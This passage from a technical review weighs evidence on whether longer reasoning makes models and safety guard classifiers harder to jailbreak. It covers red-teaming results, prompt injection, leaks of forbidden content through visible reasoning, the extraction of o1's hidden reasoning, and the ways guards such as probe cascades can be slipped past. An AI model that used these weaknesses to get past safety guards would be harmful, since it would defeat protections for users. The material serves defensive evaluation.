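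The main exception was harmful requests, which matter most for moderation. The AI attacker succeeded on these requests within a few attempts at every level of effort. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the grading. Much of the requested information has both harmful and harmless uses, so once the attacker had removed any sign of bad intent, OpenAI's policy may have permitted an answer that the automatic grader still counted as a failure. That is plausible, but it doesn't help an operator much, because more reasoning can't settle cases that the policy leaves unclear.

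A fixed test on the same kind of request gave a much more encouraging result. The researchers combined 60 harmful prompts with 35 known jailbreaks and averaged the safety scores of the worst 10 percent of answers to each prompt. This average rose almost steadily with longer reasoning. Someone who ran only this test would conclude that reasoning solves most of the problem.

OpenAI also had 40 human red-teamers attack o1-preview running at five levels of effort, without telling them which level they faced. They had to find 20 prompts per level that made the model break its policies on erotic content, illicit behavior, extremism or self-harm. The researchers then tried each successful prompt at the other levels.

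| Reasoning level | Prompts from other levels that also worked (%) | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30 | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20 | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19 | 22.6 |

The highest level took about twice as many attempts as the lowest. The three middle levels hardly differed, and with only 20 successes at each, small differences could be due to chance.

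The protection that longer reasoning gives a product depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. If every attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker with 10 attempts would succeed 61 percent of the time at the lowest reasoning level and 36 percent at the highest. With 50 attempts, the attacker would succeed 99 and 90 percent of the time. Longer reasoning therefore helps much more when the operator stops people from trying repeatedly.

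Very long reasoning can be a warning sign. At all but the lowest effort setting, attacks succeeded more often when the model's reasoning was among the longest 5 percent than when it was of median length. In some of these cases, the model was stuck in unproductive loops. Hostile input can also make a model reason less than usual, so Zaremba and colleagues suggest monitoring for unusually short reasoning.

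### Hidden and visible reasoning

OpenAI's tests assumed that the attacker couldn't read the chain of thought. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (July 2025), Wu, Xiang and colleagues examined that assumption with 12 open answering models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the reasoning length from 100 to 16,000 tokens by cutting the reasoning off at the limit or prompting the model to continue if it stopped early.

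The researchers first judged only the final answers, as if the reasoning were hidden, and got results similar to OpenAI's. When QwQ-32B's reasoning budget grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens, it ignored about 75 percent of planted instructions, up from about 35 percent, and protected a secret in about 80 percent of cases, up from about 60 percent. Longer reasoning made little difference to how often models refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70 percent of them at every length.

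When they judged the reasoning itself, as if users could read it, longer reasoning reduced robustness instead of improving it. With planted instructions, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 produced clean reasoning about 90 percent of the time at 100 tokens and less than 20 percent of the time at 16,000. On harmful requests, robustness fell by 20 to 40 percent.

The paper explains this with a simple bound. If every token has at least a chance p of revealing something forbidden, the chance that a chain of L tokens reveals something is at least

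1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

With p at 0.01 percent, the bound is 1 percent for 100 tokens and 80 percent for 16,000.

Some of the reversal follows from the way Wu and colleagues measured it. An extended chain still contains all of its earlier text, so extending it can never make it less likely to contain forbidden material. The researchers also didn't have attackers read the reasoning and revise their prompts. The experiment measures how much the reasoning leaks, and an adaptive attacker might gain more or less than that.

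The severity of the leak depends on what the attacker wants. If a model repeats a planted instruction in its reasoning and then ignores it, there is usually no harm. A leaked password or set of dangerous instructions, however, causes harm as soon as the user reads it.

Hiding the reasoning removes only part of the risk. A model that calls tools while reasoning could do harm even if nobody reads the chain. When Wu and colleagues let models call simulated tools while reasoning, the share of cases in which Phi-4's reasoning version avoided unsafe calls fell from 100 to about 87 percent as the token budget grew to 8,000. Hidden reasoning can also be exposed. In a public contest, participants got both o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal theirs at least 10 times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

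A guard's reasoning may contain little dangerous information, but it reveals the rule and the details behind the verdict, which an attacker could use to plan another attempt. Wu and colleagues did not test guards, so the size of this effect is unknown. This risk is another reason to give users a short statement of the rule instead of the full reasoning.

### Extra computation helps robust models most

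Reasoning helps little when a model misreads its input. McDonald, Lei and colleagues propose in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (October 2025) that extra computation improves robustness more when the attacked inputs resemble the model's training data. They call this the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, or RICH. Their experiments also tested answering models, this time ones that read images as well as text.

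Five of the models classified 200 images that other researchers had altered to fool AI systems. Each model answered once directly and once after a chain of thought.

| Model | Earlier training against attacks | Correct, direct (%) | Correct, with reasoning (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | none | 38.0 | 44.5 | 6.5 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | light | 56.0 | 65.5 | 9.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | extensive | 62.0 | 73.0 | 11.0 |
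| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | none | 27.0 | 27.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | none | 13.0 | 18.0 | 5.0 |

(The two large models had to choose among 1,000 labels instead of 30, so their accuracy isn't comparable with that of the others.)

The gains follow the predicted order among the three LLaVA models, but 3 points on 200 images is only six images. A stronger attack, in which the attacker had full access to the model and altered the image step by step, gave clearer evidence. Extra computation raised the average number of steps the attacker needed from 25.4 to 63.2 for the extensively trained model, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for the untrained one. However, the extra computation came from repeating part of the instruction in the prompt, so the result isn't evidence about reasoning.

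OpenAI's results on images also fit the hypothesis. According to McDonald and colleagues, attacks on the same 200 images fooled o1's image version 46 percent of the time at first and still 39 percent at the highest level of reasoning shown.

If the hypothesis holds for guards, a developer should train a guard on disguised prompts before using longer reasoning. This training can reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs, at least for images. Without reasoning, the untrained LLaVA model classified 69.5 percent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 62.0 percent for the extensively trained one.

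### Guards on unfamiliar attacks

Developers have mostly tested whether guards can recognize attacks that weren't in the training data. This is harder than an ordinary test, but the attacker usually can't change the attack in response to the guard.

Kang and Li came closest to an adaptive test in 2024. They applied six attacks to harmful prompts and measured the share that each guard flagged. R²-Guard averaged 98.7 percent, compared with 61.9 percent for Llama Guard and 74.7 percent for R²-Guard's classifiers combined without its logical rules. One of the attacks targeted a small copy of R²-Guard, and R²-Guard still flagged 97.3 percent of those prompts.

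Every prompt in the test was harmful, so these results don't show how often R²-Guard flags harmless prompts. Its logical rules may simply have raised the scores of many prompts, including harmless ones, above the threshold of 0.5. Even before any attack, R²-Guard flagged all of the harmful prompts, while the classifiers without rules flagged 88.3 percent. Comparing the two at the same false-positive rate would show how much of the gain was robustness.

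Unlike R²-Guard, RSafe writes out its reasoning. Zheng and colleagues compared RSafe with Llama Guard on WildGuardTest, which neither guard was trained on. The table shows their F1 scores.

| Guard | Direct prompts | Disguised prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, 8B | 87.2 | 60.9 | 26.3 |
| RSafe | 84.5 | 66.8 | 17.7 |
| RSafe, with the test's own categories | 89.9 | 71.7 | 18.2 |

With its usual categories, RSafe scored lower than Llama Guard on direct prompts, but its score fell less when the prompts were disguised. Reasoning may explain the smaller drop, but the two guards also differ in their base models and training, and Zheng and colleagues didn't run their version without reasoning on this test. WildGuard, which doesn't use reasoning but was trained on similar examples, scored 85.5 on disguised prompts, far above both.

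Islam and colleagues tested LR-Guard, which reasons in hidden states, on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised prompts. It caught 96.7 percent of the harmful ones, slightly more than the 96.2 percent caught by its teacher model ARBITER, which writes out its reasoning. Hidden reasoning therefore seems about as robust as written reasoning on this test. Islam and colleagues describe the test as outside LR-Guard's training domain, but it isn't very far outside, since several researchers helped build both WildJailbreak and the WildGuard data that LR-Guard trained on.

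LR-Guard wrongly flagged 9.05 percent of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak. Its precision there was still 99.0 percent, but only because about nine in ten test prompts were harmful, a share inferred from the published rates. On XSTest, whose harmless prompts only sound dangerous, LR-Guard wrongly flagged 4.0 percent and ARBITER 4.8 percent, a difference of two prompts out of 250. LR-Guard also missed three more of the 200 harmful prompts than ARBITER did.

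### A guard retrained from its own failures

Defenders can adapt too. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that Sangfor, a Chinese security company, retrains whenever a new threat gets through. The guard has 1.7 billion parameters and gives its verdict in the first token, before its explanation, so it isn't a reasoning guard.

Each round begins when staff confirm a threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training items, half of them harmless. The current guard judges each item eight times. The system keeps every item the guard got wrong at least once or judged with an average confidence of 80 percent or less.

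The system also keeps some easy items, with more from the label that the guard already handles well. Without these, the guard might overcorrect for its misses by flagging too much. The system then trains the new version from the original base model on all the data kept so far. The new version qualifies for release if its F1 on the new threat is at least 95 and its F1 on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than 5 points.

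A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time. Sangfor's earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language that the models couldn't write good training data for.

The paper gives F1 scores for six of the threats.

| Round | New threat | Original guard | Just before this round | Just after |
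|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First style of disguise | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| 2 | False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| 3 | False claims that could cause injury | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| 4 | Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| 5 | Second style of disguise | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| 6 | Third style of disguise | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Each round fixed its own threat, and the final version still scored above 96 on all six. But the earlier rounds did little to prepare the guard for later threats. Five of them raised its score on the third style of disguise by only about 11 points. Attackers who invent something new can therefore expect to succeed until staff notice the threat and the next version is ready. At 15 threats in two months, a new one appears about every four days.

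The "just after" scores don't measure resistance to an attacker who studies the new version, because the test sets stayed fixed. But the final version scored 92 to 97 on test sets the researchers built from published attacks in the same three styles, so it had learned more than the wording of Sangfor's own traffic.

The second style of disguise also shows why a robustness test needs harmless prompts. On prompts in this style, the original guard caught 97.4 percent of the harmful ones but also flagged 66.9 percent of the harmless ones, apparently because it had learned to treat the style itself as a sign of harm. Its F1 score still looked respectable at 84.1. Retraining cut the false alarm rate to 1.7 percent and left recall almost unchanged at 97.7 percent.

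### Constitutional Classifiers

Some of the most thorough adaptive testing of guards has been done on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which write no reasoning. They learn from artificial examples based on a written list of rules, the constitution. The first version, from 2025, had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. It refused 0.38 percent of production traffic and added 23 percent to computing costs, which limited its use.

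Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the system in several steps. They first introduced an exchange classifier, which reads each part of an answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless on their own. They then updated this classifier and put another, about a third of its size, in front of it to screen traffic. The smaller classifier passed on only about 10 percent. Red-teamers attacked each design.

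| Design | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.67 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.19 |

The exchange classifier's vulnerability rate is about half that of the separate classifiers, but it is based on only two vulnerabilities. If both designs were equally robust, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four. The cascade's compute savings are more certain, and it showed no clear loss of robustness.

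The final step was a linear probe, which reads the hidden states that the answering model computes anyway. For each token t with hidden state hₜ, the probe computes a logit zₜ = w·hₜ + b, where w and b are learned. In training, it averages the logits of the last M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M

Suppose M, the number of tokens averaged, is 16, and one odd token has a logit of 8 while the other 15 have −2. The average is about −1.4, which corresponds to a 20 percent probability of harm, so that one token doesn't raise an alarm. This first probe checks all traffic, and a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier, examines whatever the first probe flags.

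This system used less than a fortieth as much compute as the original exchange classifier. If those ratios hold across answering models, the first version's 23 percent overhead would fall to roughly 1 percent. In a trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges.

In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no red-teamer found a single method that drew detailed answers to all eight questions. This is strong evidence that no such method exists, but not proof. If discoveries arrived at random, finding none in 1,700 hours would still be compatible with an average rate of one every 570 hours. The result also depends on the attackers' skill. The paid red-teamers didn't find such a method against the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside that program did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

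These results show that a guard can be highly robust without writing out its reasoning, at least in a narrow field with plenty of training data. Cunningham and colleagues didn't test a reasoning guard, so reasoning might have made the system more robust, but the gain would have had to be worth a far higher cost per message.

### A test protocol

To find out whether reasoning makes a guard more robust, an operator needs to compare the reasoning guard with a version that outputs only labels and has the same base model and labelled data. The operator then sets each version's threshold to give the same false-positive rate on ordinary harmless traffic. Cunningham and colleagues used 0.1 percent, or about 10 false alarms per 10,000 harmless messages.

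Attackers then work on three versions of the system.

| Guard | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|
| Label-only | the verdict |
| Reasoning | the verdict |
| Reasoning | the verdict and the reasoning |

Comparing the first two rows shows how much reasoning helps, and comparing the last two shows how much the operator loses by making that reasoning visible, which could be more than the reasoning gained.

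Each version should face the same attack budget, measured in messages and hours, and a similar mix of human and automated attackers. The attackers should start afresh on each version. In OpenAI's red-teaming, prompts that worked at one reasoning level worked at other levels only 19 to 36 percent of the time. If the operator collected attacks on the label-only guard and replayed them on the reasoning guard, the reasoning guard would look robust because nobody had developed attacks against it.

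People should confirm that each apparent success gave the attacker a harmful and usable answer. The operator can then report the share of target requests that succeeded within 1, 10 and 100 tries, which is more useful than a single rate because products differ in how soon they suspend an account. Small counts are weak evidence that one version is safer than another. Suppose attackers succeed 10 times against one version and 5 times against the other. If the two were equally safe, a result at least that favorable to the second version would still occur by chance about one time in seven. With 20 and 10 successes, the chance is about one in twenty.

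Testers should also measure false positives on harmless prompts written in the same styles as the attacks. Ordinary traffic contains few such prompts, so a guard can meet its 0.1 percent limit on that traffic and still block nearly everyone who writes unusually, as Sangfor's original guard did. If the operator retrains the guard after the test, the new version should be tested against new attackers and on new harmless prompts.

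The operator should also record how many tokens the guard generates and how long it takes, separately for ordinary and hostile messages, and look at the slowest 1 percent as well as the average. Suppose a guard normally generates 250 tokens and has a limit of 2,500. If a tenth of messages push it to the limit, the average rises to 475 tokens and the guard needs almost twice as much computation. LR-Guard is less vulnerable to this because it always uses 32 placeholders for its reasoning.

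A guard may reach its reasoning limit without a verdict, so the operator has to decide in advance what happens to the message. If the system lets it through, an attacker can win by making the guard use up its limit, but blocking it will stop some harmless, complicated messages. Passing unfinished cases to the label-only version avoids both problems, provided that the attackers in the test can target this fallback too.
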